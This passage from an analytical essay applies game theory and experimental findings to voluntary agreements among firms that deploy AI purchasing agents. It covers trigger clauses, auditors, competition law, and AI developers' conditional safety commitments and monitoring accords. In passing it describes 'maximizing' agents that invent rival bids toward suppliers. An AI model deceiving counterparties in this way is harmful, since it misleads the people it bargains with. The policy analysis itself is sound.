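A trade body could offer its members similar rewards, such as shared accident reports and tested software for limiting what an agent can spend. A member that broke the agreement would lose access to them, while other members would keep theirs and suppliers would be no worse off.

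### Telling a breach from bad luck

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a price-fixing cartel whose members agree to restrict output. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. Because random changes in demand also affect the price, a low price alone does not prove that a competitor has broken the agreement. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume restricting output.

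In equilibrium, no firm cheats. Every firm knows that a low price must have come from weak demand, but they all punish one another anyway. If low prices went unpunished, each firm would gain by producing more than its share, and the cartel would fall apart. Green and Porter therefore argue that repeated price wars may keep collusion going, contrary to the common view that they show firms trying and failing to collude.

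The same reasoning can be applied to the deployers, again with δ = 0.8 and payoffs of 12, 10, 7 and 4. Suppose that both see the same warning sign at the end of each period. It appears 80 per cent of the time if one of them has broken the agreement, and 10 per cent of the time if neither has. After a warning, both run maximizing agents for a set number of periods. A single breach gains 2, so it has to cost more than that in expected future losses:

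| Length of punishment | Expected cost of one breach | Value of the agreement to each deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.6 | None, because breaking it pays |
| 2 periods | 2.6 | 48.1 |
| Permanent | 6.0 | 45.7 |

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 50, and without any agreement each deployer would have 35. Permanent punishment deters more than necessary, and it ends the agreement at the first false alarm, which comes after ten periods on average. Two periods of punishment prevent breaches just as well and let the deployers recover from false alarms. The best punishment is therefore the shortest one that makes a breach unprofitable.

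Even so, these deployers would spend one period in six running maximizing agents against each other, although neither had broken the agreement, and their suppliers would bear the harm each time. Better evidence would help suppliers more than a well-chosen punishment because it would reduce false alarms.

With more parties, false alarms become more frequent. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance per month of appearing to break the agreement, and any such appearance ends it for good. An agreement between two deployers has a 62 per cent chance of lasting a year, but one among ten has only a 9 per cent chance. Punishment also becomes harder to target. In Green and Porter's model, firms can't punish a single suspect, because extra output lowers the price for everyone. A deployer that responds to one competitor's suspected breach with a maximizing agent will also take orders away from competitors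 that have kept their word. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models with many players, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

### What people do in repeated games

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools 15 experiments in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas. In most, the game had a known chance of continuing after each round, which served as the discount factor. Participants played at least seven of these repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, so they could learn from experience.

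In the first round of the seventh game, 14 per cent of players cooperated when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and an average of 49 per cent did when it could. Cooperation varied widely around the second figure. When stakes were small and the game had an 87.5 per cent chance of continuing after each round, 86 per cent cooperated. Very few did in another game where mutual cooperation was also an equilibrium. In that game, a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much in a round as mutual cooperation would have gained.

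The trust threshold explains much of the difference. It was about 5 per cent in the first of these games and 80 per cent in the second. Across the experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when the threshold is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Below one half, cooperation becomes more common as the threshold falls, but only a very low threshold reliably leads most people to cooperate. Deployers might therefore break an agreement even if δ is above 0.4.

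One of the experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, included payoffs with almost the same structure as the deployers'. When the chance of another round was one in two, the threshold was about 73 per cent and an estimated 76 per cent of players always defected. When the chance was three in four, the threshold was about 27 per cent and 11 per cent of players always defected.

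These results come from players who had learned the game, experience that deployers signing their first agreement will lack. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate the effect of raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent in one typical game. Cooperation in the first round would rise from 49 to 62 per cent the first time people played, but from 20 to 81 per cent the fifteenth time. A new agreement might therefore begin with moderate compliance whether or not conditions favour cooperation, and the first few months would be a poor guide to whether it will last.

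People also adapt to errors much as Green and Porter's argument suggests they should. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse some of the players' choices at random, usually one in eight. Successful players tended not to retaliate after the first defection, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate that strategies with one or both of these features accounted for about 47 per cent of play without errors and 74 per cent with them. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

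In most of these experiments with errors, both players saw the same signal. Deployers would often see different ones, since each knows its own lost orders but not its rival's. Dal Bó and Fréchette found only three experiments on this harder problem. In one, each player privately received a report of the other's move that was right 90 per cent of the time. In the first round, 61 per cent cooperated, compared with 65 per cent when they saw the true move. In another, cooperation was 78 per cent when reports were 90 per cent accurate and 44 per cent when they were 60 per cent accurate. Players seem to tolerate a small rate of private errors, but to cooperate much less when reports are little better than guesses.

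In the third experiment, researchers sometimes lowered both players' payoffs without warning, so that a bad result could look like a betrayal. Players cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices if they learned afterwards which payoffs had been lowered, and in 21 per cent if they never did. Only 16 people took part, so this is no more than a hint that a late explanation, such as one from an audit, can still protect an agreement.

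Groups struggle to sustain cooperation if their members cannot recognise one another. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, each player was matched in every round with a random, anonymous member of a group of six or fourteen. In theory, the players could have sustained cooperation if everyone who met a defector started defecting too, because defection would then spread through the group and eventually hurt the original defector. But cooperation soon resembled that in one-off games, while fixed pairs playing for the same payoffs kept cooperating. Deployers know one another's names, but that helps only if they can tell who broke the agreement.

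### A good name

The threats considered so far come from the rival. Customers, insurers, regulators and employees can also respond to what they learn about a deployer, even if the rival does nothing.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives the classic account of how reputation can sustain cooperation. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a fixed number of rounds. Both players should defect in the last round, since there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. On this reasoning, an agreement between deployers that was certain to expire after three years would fail on the first day.

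Kreps and colleagues then suppose that one player sees a slight chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation. Its partner has a reason to cooperate as long as the imitation continues. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on how likely tit-for-tat seemed at the start but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, both therefore cooperate most of the time.

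The limit can still be high. With the deployers' payoffs and a 10 per cent doubt, Kreps and colleagues' formula guarantees cooperation only while more than about 76 periods remain. They admit that such figures are far too cautious. For similar payoffs and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, for example, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, when it should occur only in the last. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

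In a second version, each player thinks the other may sincerely prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone. A deployer would think this if it believed its rival's own harm might be high enough to give the rival the payoffs of an assurance game. The players can then cooperate until shortly before the end, but only if both have this doubt about each other. If everyone knows that one of them has ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both defect throughout. Even with doubt on both sides, they cooperate only if each expects the other to. Uncertainty about own harm can therefore help an agreement, although it destroyed one in earlier examples. A company that publicly boasts about how safe its aggressive agents are may be removing uncertainty that could help sustain cooperation.

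In the laboratory, the partner sees every move. The people who might reward a deployer for restraint see much less:

- Customers see prices and how the company handles refunds, and suppliers see how its agent bargains. Neither can tell from a low price or a blunt message whether the agent has a ceiling on its goal.
- Insurers can ask for the agent's instructions and logs before they offer cover, but the company may change the instructions the next day.
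- Regulators can usually demand records once they have a reason to investigate, which often means after somebody has been harmed.
- Employees who configure the agent know exactly what it has been told to do. They may leave or complain if they object, but confidentiality agreements and the wish to keep their jobs limit what they tell outsiders.

Suppose that a deployer with a good name earns an extra amount m per period, through loyal customers, cheaper insurance or easier recruitment. It loses this for good once a breach becomes public. Its rival never retaliates, so a breach also earns the deployer an extra 2 in every period. At δ = 0.8, the smallest m that prevents the breach depends on how likely it is to become public in each period:

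| Chance per period that a breach becomes public | Share of the future premium that a breach puts at risk | Smallest premium that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 |

If exposure is certain, the deployer's reputation has to add a quarter to its normal income of 10, which is a lot but perhaps not impossible for a company whose business depends on trust, such as a bank. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, its reputation has to be worth more than the rest of its business.

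El and Zou's experiment on sales pitches does not show whether buyers would pay such a premium, because nobody told the human readers how the seller had trained its model. A better test would show buyers two similar offers, one from a company with independently certified limits on its agents, and measure how much more they would pay for that one. It would have to use real purchases, because people can praise restraint in a survey without paying for it.

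Each company also needs its own reputation. If customers cannot tell restrained deployers from the rest, a scandal at one deployer harms them all.

Reputation can work without formal penalties if people can choose whom they deal with. Skyrms describes a model, developed with Robin Pemantle, in which players learn to seek out partners they have done well with, so stag hunters find one another and prosper. If players also copy whoever is most successful, but change partners faster than they change their behaviour, the hare hunters slowly switch to hunting stag. Deployers are in a less favourable position because a company can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon, while its customers and suppliers may need a year to move their business elsewhere.

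### What competition law allows

A deployers' agreement enforced in Green and Porter's way would closely resemble a cartel, because competitors would agree to hold back, watch one another's prices for signs of cheating, and respond to suspicious prices with a period of harder competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. A company that decides on its own to compete harder in response to a rival's low prices is usually acting within the law. It is much riskier legally to plan that response with the rival in advance, or to write it into the agreement as a right to match a breach.

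The wording of the limits also matters. If two furniture buyers agreed that neither of their agents would pay more than 80 euros for a chair, they would be fixing a purchase price, whatever their reasons. An agreement limiting how much their agents may sell would restrict output. A safer agreement would cover only how agents behave and leave each company to set its own targets in secret. It could, for instance, ban invented offers and require agents to stop once they have met their goal. European law can exempt a restriction that brings real benefits and gives consumers a fair share of them, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was necessary and left enough competition in place.

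Monitoring raises the same problem, because the instructions and logs that would prove a breach also contain prices and plans that competitors should not share. An independent auditor could read them and tell the members only whether each had complied. But hiring an auditor would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. At least one price-fixing cartel has hired an international accounting firm to check its members' sales figures. Expelling a member or refusing to deal with it could also count as a boycott if membership became necessary for doing business.

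These legal limits make breaches slower to detect. If competitors may not look at one another's logs and the auditor visits once a year, a breach can last four quarters before anyone responds. For two deployers with the payoffs used here and a quarterly discount factor of 0.8, the trust threshold would then be 97 per cent. Monthly checks would lower it to 23 per cent or less.

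## What trigger clauses can and cannot do

Suppose ten furniture buyers consider an agreement to run only bounded purchasing agents. Few of them will sign if that means giving up their maximizing agents while the other nine keep theirs. Their lawyers can make each company's duties depend on what the others do, using three kinds of clause:

- An entry threshold delays the duties until enough companies have joined. "The limits in the annex take effect thirty days after eight of the ten listed companies have signed, and bind nobody before then."
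- A matching clause keeps each limit in force only while the others respect it. "If the auditor's report finds a member outside a limit, the other members may lift that limit until a later report finds the member back within it."
- An exit clause lets members leave. "If the auditor finds that a member has broken the limits, any other member may leave the agreement at once."

A limit that lapses under a matching clause resumes without new negotiations, but members who have used an exit clause have to be persuaded to sign again.

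### Joining without the risk of being alone

An entry threshold is easiest to follow with two deployers, where the limits take effect only if both sign. Without the clause, a company that takes on the limits alone gets S. With it, a company that signs alone has no duties yet, so it runs a maximizing agent like its rival and gets P. These are the payoffs in two cases of the illustrative deployer model, with own harm of 1 and 3.5:

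| Game | Joining alone, no clause | Joining alone, with clause | Both join, both keep | Both join, one secretly breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

The last column shows what the company that breaks the agreement earns. Neither company loses anything by signing in either game, so both sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, both break the agreement and earn 7 each, as they would have without it. In the assurance game, both can keep it, but each will do so only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to comply. This is because the clause removes only the risk of joining alone, and a company that complies alone still earns 4.

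Free membership does not answer Aumann's objection that a cheat will promise as readily as an honest company. A joining fee can help, but only in the assurance game. Suppose each company must pay 3 when the agreement takes effect, perhaps for the auditor's software. A company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply expects a payoff of 7 whether it keeps or breaks the agreement. The fee reduces this to 4, which is less than the 4.5 it gets by staying out. Only companies with more confidence in their rival sign, and they do best by complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only company with a reason to pay is one that hopes to cheat a compliant rival.

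With ten companies, the drafters also have to choose how many must sign before the agreement takes effect. Suppose that payoffs change in proportion to how many others comply, and that an auditor makes secret breaches impossible, so companies decide only whether to join. In the prisoner's dilemma case, six is the smallest group whose members do better than with no agreement. They earn 7.3 each, and the four outsiders earn 10.3 each. A seventh company would earn only 8 by joining, so it stays out. Every company would rather be an outsider, so they play a game of chicken over who signs.

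With a threshold of ten, no company can stay out while the agreement is in force, but any one company can block it by refusing to join. In the assurance case, the drafters can avoid both problems by setting the threshold at six. Once six companies have joined, a seventh earns 8 by joining and 7.8 by staying out, so it joins. The other three then have even more reason to join, and all ten end up in the agreement.

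### Waiting for each other

A matching clause makes a breach less profitable. If everyone could see a breach immediately, a company in the prisoner's dilemma could not earn 12. It would choose between 10 with the limits and 7 without them, so it would comply. In practice, the clause takes effect only once the auditor reports the breach. Deployers can retaliate without a written clause, but a matching clause specifies in advance what counts as a breach, how far the others may go in response and when the limits return.

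Matching clauses are a poor way to start an agreement. If company A promises to adopt limits once company B complies with them, and B promises the same in return, both can run maximizing agents forever without breaking their promises. An entry threshold with a common starting date solves this problem.

In a large group, matching a breach can also hurt the compliant members more than the breach did. When one of ten companies breaks the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma case, the other nine still earn 9.3 each. If all nine lift their limits in reply, everyone earns 7. The nine will be tempted not to respond, and a company that expects this has less reason to comply. The threat is more believable if carrying it out does the others little harm, for example because they only withdraw shared software from the offender.

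### When a false alarm ends the agreement

An exit clause reassures nervous members when they sign, but it can destroy an agreement that everyone is keeping. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.8, an agreement that lasts forever is worth 50 to each company, while having none is worth 35. Suppose that in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that the auditor wrongly reports a breach and both companies leave for good. The value V of the agreement is then

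V = 10 + 0.8 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 35) = 47.5.

The agreement lasts 20 periods on average, or five years if the auditor reports every quarter. The 2.5 lost to false alarms is a sixth of what the agreement adds. More patient companies lose a larger share. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agreement adds 60, and false alarms take away almost half of that.

If each of ten members has a separate 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each period, and a clause releases everyone at the first alarm, the agreement lasts only two and a half periods on average and its value falls to 40.8.

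Suspending the limits for two periods and then restoring them automatically does much less damage. With two companies, the agreement is then worth 49.0. If the auditor always detects a real breach, a company that cheats for one period gains 2 but still loses 3.8 in later earnings.

The auditor could also inspect a company's logs before anyone lifts a limit. If an inspection clears nine in ten innocent companies, a false suspension happens once in 200 periods instead of once in 20. But a company that has broken the agreement can keep earning 12 during the inspection. If the inspection takes one period and confirms nine in ten real breaches, a company that cheats in that period and the one before gains 3.6, while a two-period suspension costs it only about 3.1. To deter cheating, the suspension has to last three periods, which costs the company about 4.2.

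Members should not be able to declare a breach themselves. With a one-period suspension, a company could falsely claim a breach and run a maximizing agent while the accused company was still keeping its limits. The accuser would earn 12 instead of 10, and both would then return to the agreement. To prevent this, the auditor should decide whether a breach occurred, and the suspension should begin for everyone on the same day.

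A trigger can also tighten limits. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers of the most capable AI models, describes four schemes, from voluntary pauses backed by public pressure to pauses required by law. In one, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all the developers pause if any model fails. They resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. A similar rule for purchasing agents would put every member's agents under closer supervision after a serious accident at one company, until the auditor knows the cause. A false alarm would then cost the members some money but would not expose their suppliers to ten maximizing agents. If the game were a prisoner's dilemma, each member would still be tempted to skip the extra supervision.

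### When nobody knows where the limit lies

Drafters can choose how many signatures an agreement needs, but not how much misconduct suppliers will tolerate before closing their ordering systems, and they may not know how much that is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, groups decided how much to contribute towards preventing a disaster that would strike if the group's total fell below a threshold.

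When the players knew the threshold, fear of missing it turned the game into a coordination problem, and most groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they did not see the danger.

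The same thing can happen to deployers. Suppose each of ten deployers earns an extra 2 by running a maximizing agent, but all ten lose 12 each if suppliers close their systems. If everyone knows that suppliers will tolerate two such agents and close their systems at the third, a third deployer would gain 2 and lose 12, so it doesn't run one.

Now suppose that suppliers close their systems once a certain number of agents are running, and that this number is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each additional agent raises the chance of closure by only ten percentage points. Its deployer's expected loss from that added risk is 1.2, which is less than the gain from running the agent, so every deployer runs one. The systems are then certain to close, and each of the ten deployers is 10 worse off than if they had all held back.

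If there are only five equally likely breaking points, an extra agent within that range gives its deployer an expected loss of 2.4, and holding back can again be the better choice. With these numbers, the dividing line is at six breaking points. In a second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found such a line in people's behaviour. Players often avoided the disaster when the threshold was only slightly uncertain and almost never did when it was very uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss would not matter to deployers that consider only the expected loss, since a loss equally likely to be 6 or 18 deters them as much as a certain loss of 12.

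A trade body could ask suppliers to announce what would make them close their systems. If they refuse, the agreement can set a known threshold instead, for instance by ending all limits when a third member breaks them. A deployer considering the third breach would then expect all ten members to run maximizing agents and suppliers to close their systems. This works only if the auditor counts breaches reliably, because three false findings would cause the closure the clause was meant to prevent.

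### What the AI companies have promised

AI developers have published several commitments that depend on what their rivals do. These commitments cover training and release, where one company's lead may be decisive, so they are little help in estimating what a furniture buyer would gain by breaking an agreement. But they show how companies write conditions when a lot of money is at stake.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. By its own account, this commitment applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and dropped that approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*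 (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic will delay its own work. In one, which is close to a matching clause, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The promise does not apply if even one competitor falls short. With five competitors, each independently 90 per cent likely to provide the evidence, it would apply 59 per cent of the time. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could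 wait for the others to show that they had contained the risk.

Anthropic will also delay if it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it works like an exit clause that a rival can trigger by catching up, whether or not that rival is careful. Under a third promise, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match safety measures that a competitor has introduced if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

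Neither promise to delay applies after a lead is lost but before every rival is proven safe. Anthropic addressed this gap in April. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

The matching promise fits an assurance game. A company that expected to gain by racing while everyone else was careful would be making a promise it would later want to break. But Anthropic's refusal to pause alone fits a prisoner's dilemma just as well, and a company with those payoffs might publish the same promise to improve its reputation, especially if it thought the condition would never be met.

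OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a provision closer to an exit clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

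These conditions make the provision more limited than a simple right to leave. They make a false alarm less likely, and even a real one would only partly free OpenAI from its requirements. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it describes conditions for relaxing its requirements but none for restoring them. Like Anthropic's refusal to pause alone, the provision fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

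### Going first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different approach in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps for slowing progress enough to let safety work keep up. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators such as METR permanent access to its work, similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. The second step is common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

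Sam Altman replied that evaluators with such access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Together, the two promises worked like a matching clause, although neither was conditional.

Going first makes sense in an assurance game if the rival can see the move and trusts that it will last, but in a prisoner's dilemma it lets the rival take advantage. Altman's quick reply may be only weak evidence of an assurance game, because a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down. It might want evaluators whatever its rival does, to find faults early or to reassure customers, and it would then be in a game of harmony, at least on that point.

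Amodei seems to expect different games at different steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he describes what he does when a responsible practice has attracted new recruits to Anthropic: he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If rewards like this recruiting advantage were large enough, each company would gain by being careful whatever the others did.

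He wants a law to govern the pace of development itself. The September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, calls regulation of all leading US companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This assumes that at least one company would continue while the others slowed down. A voluntary trigger clause cannot restrain such a company unless it would lose more from the others' response than it would gain by continuing. *Part 2* proposes legislation with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and rules on the overall pace.

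Amodei still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and presumes he would not. That would put Amodei in deadlock on a full pause, meaning that he prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, and no clause can help parties with that preference. If he did want one, it would still be unclear whether he would keep to the pause if he could secretly break it.

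Competition law may help explain why these promises are separate company policies rather than a contract with an entry threshold. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei's plan includes an antitrust waiver. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within two days, and a day later Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

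### The White House accord

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

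The accord's operative promises contain none of the three clauses. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the companies committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required". Signing together partly served as an entry threshold, because no company had to go first. The wording fits a game of harmony, in which each company benefits from checking its own models whatever its rivals do. That is plausible for controls that stop a model from breaking into the wrong computer system, since they also reduce harm to the company itself. The accord does not ask any company to slow down or build less ambitious agents, which are the steps a rival could exploit.

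The accord also leaves each company much freedom in how it complies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Without these, a matching clause would be hard to add, because a weak report might result from a company's carelessness or just from a stricter auditor.

### Events that someone can check

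Anthropic's policy also shows how hard it is to define a triggering event. Version 3.0's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company revised the threshold in April and again in July. It decided, for instance, that a model would not count if AI tools were speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

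The New Indian Express makes a related point about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk made a similar distinction in his response to Amodei, doubting that research would slow down but thinking that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

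Embedded evaluators are meant to make the hidden part of the work visible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards to work better with them, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. Evaluators may also depend financially on the companies they check. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. An auditor with that much to lose might hesitate to report a breach, so a trade body would do better to pay its auditor from all members' dues and let no single member dismiss it.

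Deployers could make the auditor's task easier by tying trigger clauses to conduct that leaves evidence outside the company. For example, a supplier can keep the message in which a purchasing agent invented a rival bid, and a customer can document an unanswered refund request. An agreement could let members suspend a limit only after the auditor had confirmed this kind of misconduct. Outsiders cannot see the ceilings on agents' goals, so the agreement could use regular inspections of instructions and logs to check them.
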